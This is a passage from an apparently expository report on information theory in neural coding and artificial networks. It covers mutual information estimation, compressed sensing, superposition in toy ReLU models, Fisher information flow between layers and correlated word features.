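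The proof uses the same arithmetic as the birthday problem. If a million recorded states are all different, they could come from a practically endless variety of states, or from a set of a few trillion equally likely ones, because a million draws from a set that large would probably include no repeats. In the second case the entropy is only about 40 bits, and mutual information can't exceed entropy. The data can't rule out this case, so a method that is reliable for every distribution can't return a much higher number.

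The limit applies to guarantees that assume nothing about the distribution. An estimate without a guarantee may still be close to the truth, and McAllester and Stratos propose one that did better than other estimates on artificial data. Assumptions about the distribution can also make stronger guarantees possible. Goldfeld and colleagues could prove how fast their estimate converges because they knew the exact distribution of the noise they had added. For one of their plots, guaranteeing an error within a tenth of the plotted range still required four billion samples. They used four million, after checking that more made no difference.

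### Thirty-two stimuli and thousands of neurons

Neuroscientists have trouble measuring information even far below 47 bits, because they have few trials and a vast number of possible responses. With too few trials, the error can be as large as the information itself. In their paper on *MINT*, a software toolbox for such calculations, Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2025) recommend counting response patterns directly only for groups of two or three neurons. For larger groups, they advise reducing the responses first, for example with a decoder.

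Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, instead make a strong assumption about the noise. They treat neurons as independent once the stimulus is fixed, so the probability of a whole pattern is the product of the single-cell probabilities:

P(r|s) = P(r₁|s) × P(r₂|s) × … × P(r_N|s).

With 32 stimuli and N neurons that either fire or stay silent, this replaces 32 × 2^N unknown probabilities with 32 × N, all of which an experiment can measure. The sum over patterns is still too long to compute, so a computer samples it by picking a stimulus at random, generating a response from the model, and calculating log₂[P(r|s)/P(r)]. Averaging 10,000 such values gives an estimate of the mutual information. To correct for limited data, the estimate is repeated on fractions of the recording and extrapolated to an unlimited one.

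They applied the method to four existing recordings, each with 32 equally likely stimuli or positions, so the neurons could carry at most 5 bits of information about the stimulus or position.

| Recording | Neurons | Neurons that halve the uncertainty | Neurons that come within 1% of 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse visual cortex, gratings | 8,991 | 63 | 613 |
| Mouse visual cortex, natural images | 11,523 | 71 | 513 |
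| Mouse hippocampus, position on a track | 1,485 | 174 | Not reached |
| Salamander retina, moving bar | 53 | Not given | Not reached |

In all four, the remaining uncertainty fell by a roughly constant percentage with each added neuron. Independent neurons should behave like this, since each one multiplies the odds against the wrong stimuli by some average factor. For the gratings, the fall was about 1 per cent per neuron. The theory predicts 11 per cent for imaginary neurons whose firing probabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, so the real neurons are much less selective than the imaginary ones.

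This saturation is compatible with the finding by Moosavi and colleagues that Fisher information in mouse visual cortex grows without limit, because the ceiling of 5 bits comes from the number of stimuli. A choice between two gratings likewise limits mutual information to 1 bit, and 64 equally likely gratings would raise the ceiling to 6 bits. If the tilt varied continuously and the neurons already estimated it precisely, each fourfold increase in Fisher information would halve the typical error and add about 1 bit, with no ceiling.

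The result also isn't evidence against a limit on Fisher information, because the model assumes independent noise, which contains no differential correlations. Li and colleagues checked this assumption by comparing the measured covariances between neurons with those the model predicts from shared tuning. The match was good for gratings, weaker for natural images and the hippocampus, and poor for the retina. Even a good match wouldn't rule out differential correlations, which can be too weak for this comparison to detect. The figure of 613 neurons therefore holds for the model, and the real population might need more. Li and colleagues say the next step is models with shared noise.

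### Bits that a decoder can use

Another response to these problems is to count only the bits that an observer could extract. Xu and colleagues, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), give the example of an opponent's encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the opponent's plans but are useless to someone who can't break the code.

Their measure starts with a decoder class V, such as all linear decoders. Each decoder in the class looks at X and gives a probability for every value of Y, and its score is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. Write H_V(Y|X) for the lowest score that the class can achieve, and H_V(Y) for the lowest score when the decoders see no input. The usable information is the difference:

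I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible decoder, this is ordinary mutual information. Under some restrictions on V, it reduces to statistics such as R², the share of variance that a regression explains.

The two neurons that agree for picture A and disagree for picture B carry 1 bit about the picture, but decoders that turn a weighted sum of the two counts into a probability can't use any of it. If we add a third unit that fires only when both neurons fire, the sum of the first two counts minus twice the third is 0 for every A and 1 for every B. The usable information is then 1 bit, although the third unit adds no information that the first two didn't already contain.

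*Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing can make existing information easier to extract without breaking the rule that it can't create information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) makes the same point about decrypting a message. Making information easier to extract is a better description of what a deep network's layers do than compression. In a deterministic tanh network, I(X;T) stays constant from layer to layer, while the information about the label that a simple decoder can use may grow.

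Usable information is also easier to estimate. *Data Checklist* notes that the value estimated from a finite sample stays within a known distance of the true value. But every value depends on the chosen class of decoders, and a class that is too simple misses information a better decoder would find. With overlapping features, for instance, the value depends on whether the class includes decoders that exploit how few features are active at once.

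In an artificial network, the design of the next layer suggests which class of decoders to consider, because its units can only take weighted sums and apply a fixed function to them. But the class includes every possible choice of weights, and the next layer has only one, so a decoder in the class may extract information that the next layer doesn't use. Ritchie and colleagues raised the same objection to linear decoders. For the corresponding problem in animals, Lorenz and colleagues' toolbox includes a measure called intersection information, which counts only the information about the stimulus that also informs the animal's choice.

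## More variables than neurons: recovering sparse causes

When a layer stores more features (M) than it has dimensions (N), a decoder needs extra information to recover the feature values, such as that all but k of them are zero. Compressed sensing is the mathematical theory of when this sparsity is enough and how to find the feature values.

Collect the feature values in a list x and the activations in a list y. The sum of features x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … then becomes

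y = Wx,

where W is a matrix with N rows and M columns, and column i holds the direction dᵢ. The same equation describes N neurons whose responses are weighted sums of M possible causes in the outside world.

### Many mixtures, one pair of numbers

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give an example with colours. A layer with two dimensions stores three features, the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, along directions 120 degrees apart:

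W = [1, −0.5, −0.5; 0, 0.87, −0.87],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. On a scale from 0 to 9, a dark red with 3 units of red gives y = (3, 0). A salmon pink with 9 units of red and 6 each of green and blue gives exactly the same y, because equal amounts of the three colours cancel out. Adding any amount to all three values leaves y unchanged, so infinitely many lists fit it, if we allow negative amounts.

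| Red, green, blue | Nonzero values | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 9, 6, 6 | 3 | 21 | 153 |
| 0, −3, −3 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| 2, −1, −1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The dark red is the only solution with a single nonzero value. Solutions with two nonzero values aren't unique, since 6 units of red with 3 of green give the same y as 3 of red with −3 of blue. But Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that if amounts can't be negative, every mixture of up to two colours has its own y. The layer then can't represent salmon or white, which contain all three colours.

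Finding the list with the fewest nonzero values generally means trying one active set after another, which takes far too long with thousands of features. Minimising the sum of absolute values is much easier, and in the table it also gives the dark red. Minimising the sum of squares would give 2, −1, −1, because squaring penalises one large value more than several small ones. A linear decoder can compute that answer, but the answer represents a pure red as a mixture.

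### When the sparsest solution is unique

Give every direction length one, and let the coherence μ be the largest overlap |dᵢ·dⱼ| between any two of them. If

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2,

then at most one x with k or fewer nonzero values fits a given y.

To see why, suppose that two such lists fit. Their difference z has at most 2k nonzero values, and Wz is zero. Let zᵢ be the value in z with the largest magnitude, and read Wz along dᵢ. The reading is zᵢ plus interference from at most 2k − 1 other values, each no larger than zᵢ in magnitude and multiplied by an overlap of at most μ. The interference is therefore at most (2k − 1)μ|zᵢ| in magnitude. Since the reading is zero, the interference must cancel zᵢ, which requires (2k − 1)μ ≥ 1, and the condition rules that out. Donoho and Elad showed in 2003 that minimising the sum of absolute values finds the unique solution under the same condition.

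For the three colours μ is 0.5, so the condition covers only k = 1. It is also demanding in larger systems. With M = 10,000 features and k = 10 active at once, μ must be below 1/19. In N dimensions the coherence can't be lower than √[(M − N)/(N(M − 1))], a limit called the Welch bound, so even the best arrangement needs at least 349 dimensions. Random directions need far more, because even in 10,000 dimensions, where each feature could have its own dimension, a few of the 50 million pairs would almost certainly overlap by more than 1/19.

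### Why random directions are good enough

The coherence condition treats every overlap as if it were as large as the largest one, and all interference as if it had the same sign. With random directions, most overlaps are much smaller, and the positive ones partly cancel the negative ones. The restricted isometry property is a better test because it applies to whole sets of directions. W has this property if it roughly preserves the Euclidean length of every list with at most 2k nonzero values. Two different lists with k nonzero values then can't give the same y, because their difference has at most 2k nonzero values and W can't map it to zero.

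Suitable random matrices have this property once N is of order

k log(M/k),

and minimising the sum of absolute values then recovers every x with at most k nonzero values exactly. Shi and colleagues trace this result to work by Candès and others in 2006. It also holds up under noise. As Vompa (2026) explains in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, if W changes squared lengths by less than about 41 per cent, bounded noise in y causes only a bounded error in the recovered x.

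For M = 10,000 and k = 10, k ln(M/k) is about 69. The number of dimensions needed is 69 times a constant that depends on how one draws W and how strong a guarantee one wants. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 features from 10,000, so identifying the active ones takes about 111 bits, or 77 nats, which is close to 69. The number of dimensions needed therefore grows roughly in line with the information needed to identify the active features.

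The number of bits alone does not set a minimum on N, though. If every feature is either on or off, a single number with 10,000 binary digits could record them all, one digit per feature. This is a linear code, with N = 1 and powers of two as the entries of W, but even slight noise would make most of the digits unreadable. Shi and colleagues point out that a finite number of dimensions limits the number of distinguishable messages only if precision is also limited. If noise left 16 distinguishable levels in each measurement, a measurement could carry at most 4 bits, and identifying the active set would take at least 28 measurements.

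### Sparse codes in the brain

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied the equation to vision. In their model, y is a small patch of a photograph, x is the activity of a set of model neurons, and each column of W is the pattern of light and dark that one neuron contributes to the patch. Their program searched for patterns that reproduce natural images accurately while leaving most neurons nearly inactive on any one patch. It found small, tilted, striped patterns that resemble the stimuli that most strongly activate simple cells, a class of neurons in the primary visual cortex.

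The neurons here are the unknowns x, not the measurements y. In later work, Olshausen and Field used more neurons than a patch has dimensions. The visual cortex similarly has many more cells than incoming fibres from the eye.

Their result shows that natural image statistics and a preference for sparse activity are together enough to produce such patterns. It doesn't show that the visual cortex carries out this optimisation, because other learning rules, such as searching for statistically independent components, produce similar patterns.

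However, a circuit could plausibly do the minimising. One standard algorithm starts with every value in x at zero. It adjusts each value in proportion to how well its direction matches the part of y that x doesn't yet account for. Then it moves every value a fixed amount toward zero, stopping at zero, and repeats. In a circuit, each neuron would receive excitation in proportion to how well the input matches its direction, and inhibition from active neurons with overlapping directions.

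In a 2012 review, Surya Ganguli and Haim Sompolinsky discussed proposals that brain areas use compressed sensing to communicate. A long-range pathway may have far fewer fibres than the sending area has neurons. If activity in that area is sparse, the fibres could carry mixtures of the neurons' signals, and the receiving area could recover the original pattern or work directly with the mixtures. Mathematically, such a scheme can work if the activity is sparse enough and the noise low enough, but it is a conjecture that real pathways work this way. Testing it would require measuring how sparse the sending area's activity is, how the fibres mix it, and what the receiving cells do with the result.

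### How many dimensions each decoder needs

Sparse optimisation takes many steps, whereas the next layer of an artificial network has to read its input in one step. Several papers from 2026 calculate how many extra dimensions the simpler decoders need. The table compares their results with sparse optimisation, and the decoder in every row can use the true W.

| Decoder | Order of N | Inputs covered | What it recovers | Noise | Directions in W |
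|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Between (k²/log k) log(M/k) and k² log M | Every sparse input | Values within a tolerance | None | Designed together with the decoder |
| One linear map | k log M | A given input, with high probability | Values within a tolerance | Small, independent | Random |
| One thresholded layer | k log M | Random on-or-off inputs, with high probability | The active set | None | Evenly spread, small overlaps |
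| One thresholded layer | k² | Every sparse on-or-off input | The active set | None | Overlaps all the same size |
| Sparse optimisation | k log(M/k) | Every sparse input | Exact values, or close ones with noise | Bounded | Random or similar |

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, look for a single linear readout that recovers every feature value to within a tolerance ε, whichever k features are active. One solution is to read along the feature directions themselves and keep the overlap between any two below ε/k, so that interference from k active features never exceeds ε. A space of N dimensions can hold M such directions when N is of order k² log M. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

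They also prove that no other linear readout does much better. The table of overlaps between M readout directions and M feature directions has rank at most N. If N is too small, some readout overlaps by more than ε/k with at least 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so an input that activates only k of those features shifts the reading by more than ε. For on-or-off features, this lower bound on N still holds when the readout adds a bias and a rising activation function such as ReLU.

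These bounds describe how the width grows, but they are of little use for our example. With a tolerance of 0.5, the random construction would need over 14,700 dimensions for 10,000 features, and the lower bound on errors in the values applies only to tolerances above 0.71.

Inputs whose features all push one reading the same way are rare, however. Vompa fixes an active set, draws the directions at random, and asks how likely a linear readout is to fail. Without noise, the chance that any of the M readings is off by ε or more is at most δ if

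N ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2M/δ).

For a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, our example needs about 1,160 dimensions. Ten randomly chosen active features then typically disturb a reading by about √(k/N), or 0.09. But someone who knew the directions could pick the ten features that overlap most with the one being read. Together they would add about 1 to the reading, making an absent feature look fully present. A 1 per cent failure rate also still allows failures on more than 10³¹ different active sets.

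Vompa's result allows for noise that is independent across dimensions and of order 1/√(log M). Noise and interference use up the same tolerance, so more of one leaves less room for the other. The result doesn't cover noise that moves y along dᵢ, which would act like differential correlations.

When a network represents M features in N dimensions and M is larger than N, linear readouts cannot all be exact, even without noise. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) show in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that if each readout gives 1 for its own feature, the squared responses to other features, averaged over all pairs, are at least (M − N)/(N(M − 1)). A decoder that only has to report which features are on can still be perfect, as long as interference never pushes a reading across the threshold.

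Ivanitskiy and colleagues study the decoder ReLU(WᵀWx + b), which projects the activations Wx onto each feature direction and uses the bias b as a threshold. If the directions are evenly spread with little overlap, and each feature is active at random, then with high probability the decoder identifies which features are active. This holds for up to order N/log M active features, where N is the number of neurons and M is the total number of features.

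Recovery can succeed on every input with k active features only if k is at most of order √N. When all the overlaps have the same size and M is greater than N + 1, the exact limit on k is equivalent to the coherence condition, k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. For example, with M = 50 features in N = 25 dimensions, μ is 1/7, so the layer can recover any 3 active features but not every set of 4. In one illustration, it still recovers a set of 6.

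A later layer often needs combinations of features rather than individual features. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculate when one thresholded layer can detect, for every pair of features, whether both are active. For random directions and random inputs, their formulas give a requirement of about 1,150 to 1,840 dimensions in our example. The formulas are accurate only for very large systems. The lower figure is for getting every output right on almost every trial, with the best possible threshold. The higher figure is for keeping the average number of errors close to zero, with the threshold fixed halfway between one active feature and two. Rare trials can produce many errors at once, which raises the average even when nearly all trials are perfect.

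### What the guarantees take for granted

The directions in trained networks aren't necessarily random. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 matrices of directions from language models and calculated the least interference any linear readout could achieve with each. It was 0.6 to 20 per cent above the theoretical minimum, compared with at most 0.05 per cent for random directions. Widths calculated for random directions may therefore be too small for these models.

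An investigator recording a brain or a trained network doesn't have W either, and has to estimate it from the activity. Different sets of directions might describe the same recordings. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) shows that sparsity can narrow the choice. If the features occur in every combination, any smaller set of directions that still describes every input perfectly must use at least twice as many features for some input.

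If W is known, overlap alone doesn't make activations ambiguous. In the earlier example, a reading of 0.3 along dᵢ could mean that feature i was weakly present or that feature j was fully present. The whole activation vector distinguishes the two cases, because 0.3dᵢ and dⱼ are different points. But the vector can't rule out combinations of many features that add up to the same point. A decoder excludes those by relying on sparsity, which is a property of the inputs and can't be determined from a single y.

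How much information can be recovered also depends on the decoder. With the same 10,000 features, sparse optimisation may recover all the values from a layer too narrow for a linear readout to do so.

The colour example shows how this affects content. Suppose the input to the two-dimensional layer is salmon pink, so that y is (3, 0), and a decoder that allows at most two colours returns dark red. If all earlier inputs were mixtures of one or two colours, (3, 0) had always occurred with dark red, which is a reason to say that it now misrepresents the salmon. But one could also say that (3, 0) has always stood for "dark red or salmon", and that the decoder's assumption is wrong. The equation y = Wx is the same on both interpretations, so it can't be used to choose between them.

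## A toy network that stores more features than it has dimensions

Compressed sensing explains how a decoder can recover sparse features from a narrow layer, but not whether training would lead a network to store features this way. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training very small networks on artificial data. They knew exactly what the features were and could look up each one's direction in the weights.

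An input is a list x of M feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into N activations, h = Wx, and then tries to reconstruct it by reading along the same directions:

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

As before, the columns of W are the feature directions, and the bias b acts as a threshold. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of

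Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance that the experimenters gave to feature i. They also trained a linear version, without the ReLU.

### From dropping features to overlapping them

One experiment had 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear network always stored the five most important features at right angles and ignored the other 15. When every feature was always active, the ReLU network did the same. But as features became rarer, it also stored some of the others, along directions that overlapped. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, initially in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

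Opposite directions work well because of the ReLU. If only one feature of a pair is active, its partner's reading is negative, and the ReLU correctly sets it to zero. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference, but it lowers the readings of active features as well, so the network learns slightly longer directions to compensate.

This only works if overlapping features are rarely active together. With 20 features that are each active 1 per cent of the time, about 91 per cent of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one. If each feature is active half the time, only about one in 52,000 of those inputs contains exactly one.

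With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the network used half a dimension per feature over a wide range of sparsity, again by pairing features in opposite directions. At other levels of sparsity, it arranged features in triangles (three in two dimensions), pentagons (five in two) and tetrahedra (four in three). Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this neat geometry is peculiar to the toy model and say it is very unclear how much of their results carries over to real networks.

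### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and a single activation, h = f₁ − f₂. Shi and colleagues solve it exactly for features that are either on (1) or off (0), each on with probability p, independently of the other. A ReLU decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). It is right about both features unless they are on together, when they cancel and it reports both as off. This happens with probability p². Since each feature has a variance of p(1 − p), the share of the variance that the decoder explains is

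R² = 1 − p²/[p(1 − p)] = 1 − p/(1 − p).

The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2. When p is 0.01, the estimate is 0.51 if only feature 1 is on and −0.49 if only feature 2 is on. A linear decoder has to respond as strongly to negative values of h as to positive ones, so half of its response to h comes from feature 2.

| Probability p | Variance explained by ReLU decoder | Variance explained by best linear decoder |
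|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 50% |

With a linear decoder, sharing the dimension does not reduce the total error. It leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, so the total squared error is p(1 − p), the same as storing one feature perfectly and always guessing the average for the other. The ReLU decoder has a total error of 2p², which is lower when p is below a third.

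Elhage and colleagues found that in networks with two features and one dimension, the best arrangement changes abruptly from dropping one feature to storing both as the features become rarer. They trained these networks at many combinations of sparsity and relative importance, and also calculated the error of each arrangement directly.

The linear score of 50 per cent greatly understates how much information h carries about either feature. At p = 0.01, h removes about 98 per cent of an observer's uncertainty about f₁. The only ambiguous value is zero, which could mean that both features are off or both are on. As with the colours, W alone gives no reason to prefer either interpretation. Both being off is about 10,000 times more likely only because the features are rare.

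### Interference as noise

In a wide layer, interference consists of many small contributions instead of one large one. The following calculation, which is this report's own, treats interference the way a neuroscientist would treat noise and assumes independent features with random directions.

In N dimensions, the overlap dᵢ·dⱼ between two random directions averages zero, and its square averages 1/N. If every feature's value has variance v, each other feature therefore adds about v/N to the variance of a reading along dᵢ, and all of them together add about

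Mv/N.

A toy network might store 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. A feature that is active at strength 1 with a small probability p has a variance of about p.

| Probability p | Features active at once, on average | Variance from interference | Standard deviation | Linear Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 10 |

Suppose a decoder counts a feature as active if its reading exceeds 0.5. At p = 0.001, it reports an absent feature about once in every 17 inputs. At p = 0.01, it correctly reports about 94 of the 100 active features on a typical input, but also reports about 560 that are absent. With this decoder, the same layer with the same directions is thus nearly perfect when features are rare and almost useless when they are ten times as common.

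A linear decoder does badly in both cases. Even at p = 0.001, the interference has ten times the variance of the feature. Shi and colleagues show that when the directions are spread as evenly as possible, choosing the readout freely can reduce the total squared error by a factor of M/N, which is ten here. But the best readout just multiplies every reading by 0.1, and it explains only N/M of the variance, or 10 per cent. With two features in one dimension, N/M is a half, which gives the 50 per cent in the earlier table.

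### The counterpart of differential correlations

In the monkey's motion neurons, differential correlations put a ceiling on information because they move the population exactly as a change of stimulus would. Ordinary overlap between features doesn't do this. Part of a typical overlapping direction lies at right angles to dᵢ, so a better choice of weights can use the rest of the activation vector to cancel some of the interference. For random directions, the best unbiased linear readout reduces its variance from about vM/N to about

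v(M − N)/N.

This removes only a tenth of the variance when there are ten times as many features as dimensions, but two thirds when there are 1.5 times as many. It removes all of the variance when there are at least as many dimensions as features.

Suppose instead that the error comes from an earlier layer, which overestimates feature i by a random amount δ, so the activations contain (xᵢ + δ)dᵢ. The linear Fisher information about xᵢ then can't exceed one divided by the variance of δ, as with the errors that motion neurons inherit. In the table, δ has a standard deviation of 0.05, and there are again 10,000 features, each active with probability 0.001.

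| Dimensions N | Interference left by the best linear readout (variance) | Information without upstream error | Information with upstream error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 111 | 87 |
| 5,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 286 |
| 9,000 | 0.0001 | 9,000 | 383 |
| 10,000 or more | 0 | No limit | 400 |

When two features share a single direction, no choice of readout weights can separate them. If their directions nearly coincide, with an overlap of 0.99, a readout can respond to one and ignore the other, but its weights have to be so large that independent noise in the activations adds about 50 times as much variance to the estimate as it would if the directions were orthogonal.

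As with the motion neurons, an upstream error also raises the question of whether the activations stand for the property of the input or for what the earlier layer indicated. In an artificial network, researchers can at least inspect the earlier layer and measure δ directly.

### Where interference stops resembling noise

The same input always produces the same interference, so measuring noise covariance as neuroscientists do, with the whole stimulus fixed, would give zero. To measure interference, an experimenter has to hold one feature fixed and vary the others. The result depends on which inputs the experimenter chooses. In the example above, the information about a feature falls from 100 to 10 when the other features become ten times as common.

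Interference also doesn't follow a Gaussian distribution, especially when few features are active. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would push an absent feature's reading above 0.5 about 3 times in 10 million. Interference with the same standard deviation does so about 60 times in 10 million, because some inputs happen to contain far more than ten active features. Linear Fisher information doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on averages and covariances.

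Most importantly, a decoder can subtract interference, whereas it can't subtract random fluctuations inside a neuron unless other neurons share them. Given the values of all the other features, it can remove their contributions from h, leaving exactly xᵢdᵢ. It could first identify the features with the clearest readings, subtract them, and then read the weaker ones again. Sparse optimisation also uses this fact, but estimates all the features jointly.

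### Neurons that mix stimuli

When an animal sees several objects at once, both interference and noise affect its neurons' responses. Eurich (2002) used Fisher information to calculate how accurately a population can encode several stimuli together, including the simple case where the response to all of them is the sum of the responses to each. Orhan and Ma (2015), in *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, calculated how much information is lost when neurons mix stimuli, and found that common forms of mixing usually reduce information more than even large increases in the neurons' variability do.

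A small example shows why the loss can be so large. One group of neurons responds mainly to stimulus 1 and another mainly to stimulus 2, but a share w of each group's response comes from the other stimulus. Each group's total response has independent noise with variance 1.

| Share w from the other stimulus | Smallest variance for stimulus 1, other stimulus known | Smallest variance for stimulus 1, other stimulus unknown |
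|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 2 | No finite value |

If stimulus 2 is known, the decoder can subtract its effect, and mixing at most doubles the variance. If the decoder has to estimate both stimuli, it must take a difference between two similar responses, which magnifies their noise. Certain noise correlations reduce the added variance, as Orhan and Ma also found. In the example with w = 0.4, a correlation of +0.5 lowers the variance from 13 to 7 because some of the noise cancels in the difference.

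In Elhage and colleagues' network, by contrast, activations contain no random noise, so two different mixtures of two features always allow exact recovery. Mixing becomes a problem when there are more features than activations. A real population may have both noise and more features than neurons, in which case a decoder can't remove interference without also amplifying noise.

Orhan and Ma interpret some of the benefits of attention as coming from separating mixed stimuli, rather than only from strengthening responses or reducing noise. If so, the information available to a reader would depend on what the animal attends to, even if the stimuli stay the same.

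However, *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (2020) finds that some mixed codes, in which neurons respond to combinations of features, can make stimuli easier to tell apart in noise. The four bars from the earlier example have two orientations and two contrasts. In an unmixed code, one neuron fires for each orientation and one for each contrast, so every bar activates two of the four neurons. If each active neuron responds with strength 1, two bars that differ in one property are 1.41 units apart. In a mixed code, each neuron fires for just one bar, with a strength of 1.41 so that the total energy is the same. Every pair of bars is then 2 units apart, so noise is less likely to turn one response into another.

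This is consistent with Orhan and Ma's result. Adding two responses together can make different pairs of stimuli look alike, while giving each combination its own neuron moves the responses to those pairs further apart. But the number of neurons this requires grows quickly with the number of properties. Ten properties with two values each would need 1,024 neurons, one per combination, whereas an unmixed code with one neuron per value would need 20.

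### Fisher information from layer to layer

If an artificial network's input is noisy, one can follow the input's Fisher information through the layers without treating interference as noise. Weimar, Rachbauer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fisher Information Flow in Artificial Neural Networks*, using a network that estimates the horizontal position of a small figure on a slide. They dimmed the light until the camera's noise was much stronger than the image, so repeated pictures of the same position differed considerably.

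Fisher information about the position can't increase from one layer to the next if each layer receives only the output of the layer before. It can decrease wherever a layer has fewer units than the last, or an activation function gives different inputs the same output. Before training, the network lost a lot of the information at such steps. After training, about 80 per cent reached the output. With artificial Gaussian data, almost all of it did, although the network reduced each input to a single number.

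Weimar and colleagues have good evidence for why the image network lost a fifth. When they trained further networks on narrower ranges of positions, the loss shrank, and it disappeared when they used only the three central positions, where they had measured the information. A single network therefore seems to lose some precision at each position because it has to cover many.

Mutual information can't track these changes because it is typically infinite here, as in the information bottleneck dispute. Fisher information stays finite because it measures how well an observer could detect a small change in position despite the camera's noise. That noise comes from the data, so none has to be added.

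The method estimates the information in each layer's activations from linear Fisher information, which can miss a great deal. For example, linear Fisher information is zero if a variable changes only the spread of the data and not its average. The method therefore passes each layer's activations through a random nonlinear expansion into more dimensions, and increases the number of dimensions until linear Fisher information stops rising. The expansion only makes existing information easier for a linear decoder to use. In a test where the true value was 100 and linear Fisher information began at zero, the estimate approached the true value. The layers of the image network needed little of this correction.

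*Detection of weak signals under arbitrary noise distributions* (Zschetzsche, Weimar and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to maximise linear Fisher information at its output. The network was meant to detect weak periodic signals in magnetic sensor recordings, where occasional large spikes overwhelm an ordinary linear detector. It learned to shrink the spikes, and detection improved greatly.

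Suppose a measurement's noise has a standard deviation of 10 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise. The overall variance is 10.9, so the linear Fisher information about a small shift is 0.09. If a network first limits every value to the range from −1.5 to 1.5, the information rises to 0.69. The ReLU in the toy network similarly removes interference errors that a purely linear readout would pass on.

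Weimar and colleagues show that a network trained to estimate one variable can preserve nearly all the information about it while discarding most of the image. They don't show how the network would treat thousands of features that compete for the same dimensions. Their method could in principle measure this if someone held one feature fixed and let the others vary. The answer would then depend on how often the other features occur, as in the calculation above.

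### Interference that adds to the signal

The features so far have been independent, unlike words in real text. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* studies what difference this makes. Its features are the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as prepositions. A feature is 1 if its word occurs in a passage and 0 otherwise. The network has the same design as the ReLU network of Elhage and colleagues.

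The two-feature example shows how much interference from a correlated feature can help. Suppose f₁ and f₂ have equal variance and a correlation of c. If they point in opposite directions, the network stores f₁ − f₂, and the best linear decoder explains (1 − c)/2 of each feature's variance. If they share a direction, the network stores f₁ + f₂, and the decoder explains (1 + c)/2. With c = 0.8, these are 10 per cent and 90 per cent. Opposite pairs suited rare, independent features, but they are the worse choice for this decoder when the features are positively correlated.

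In the text experiment, "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", and the two words often occur together. If a passage mentions all twelve months, their contributions nearly cancel, so a list of months doesn't make the network output "Christmas". The directions for the months form a circle, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. No two are at right angles, but a linear decoder still explains 98 per cent of the variance in which months are present.

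The network relies more on such correlations when it has few dimensions or when training penalises large weights. Storing M features that each need a direction of about length one requires a total squared length of about M. If most of the variation in the data lies along N shared patterns, the network can reconstruct it with a total squared length of about N. The same network can use both methods. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most common words to the chosen standard of half the variance, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder.

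A circle of directions doesn't always come from correlated features. Networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, also arrange numbers in a circle, even though no pair of numbers occurs together more often than any other. In a related test, a network learned to predict the direction from one American city to another, and a linear decoder could recover the cities' coordinates from its activations. When the experimenters kept only the part of the activations that carried the coordinates, the network's accuracy fell only from 98 per cent to 93 per cent. When they removed that part, accuracy dropped to 22 per cent. The structure in this network comes from the two coordinates it uses, rather than from a thousand overlapping features. Someone who saw only the arrangement of the directions might not know which explanation was right.

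Correlations can increase the information about a feature while making it less clear what the reading represents. The network barely detected "Beatles" when it was the only word in an input. It did much better on real passages, and the other words improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of those containing "Beatles". The results were similar for the band members' surnames. The reading for "Beatles" is therefore good evidence that the word is present, but much of the reading comes from other words that often appear with it.

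The reading could stand for the word, in which case the network makes a mistake when the word appears alone. It could also stand for a passage about the band, in which case the reading should be low for the isolated word. The first interpretation has some support, because the bias and the ReLU suppress the reading for similar passages that don't contain the word, and because training rewarded the network for reconstructing words, not topics. In this experiment, the researchers had decided in advance that the features were words, but nobody has supplied a list of features for a language model.

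## Language model features: what has been recovered and what it shows

To study a language model's features, researchers must identify which properties its activations represent and along which directions. They can choose a property in advance and test for it, or they can search for directions with an algorithm and then work out what each one responds to.

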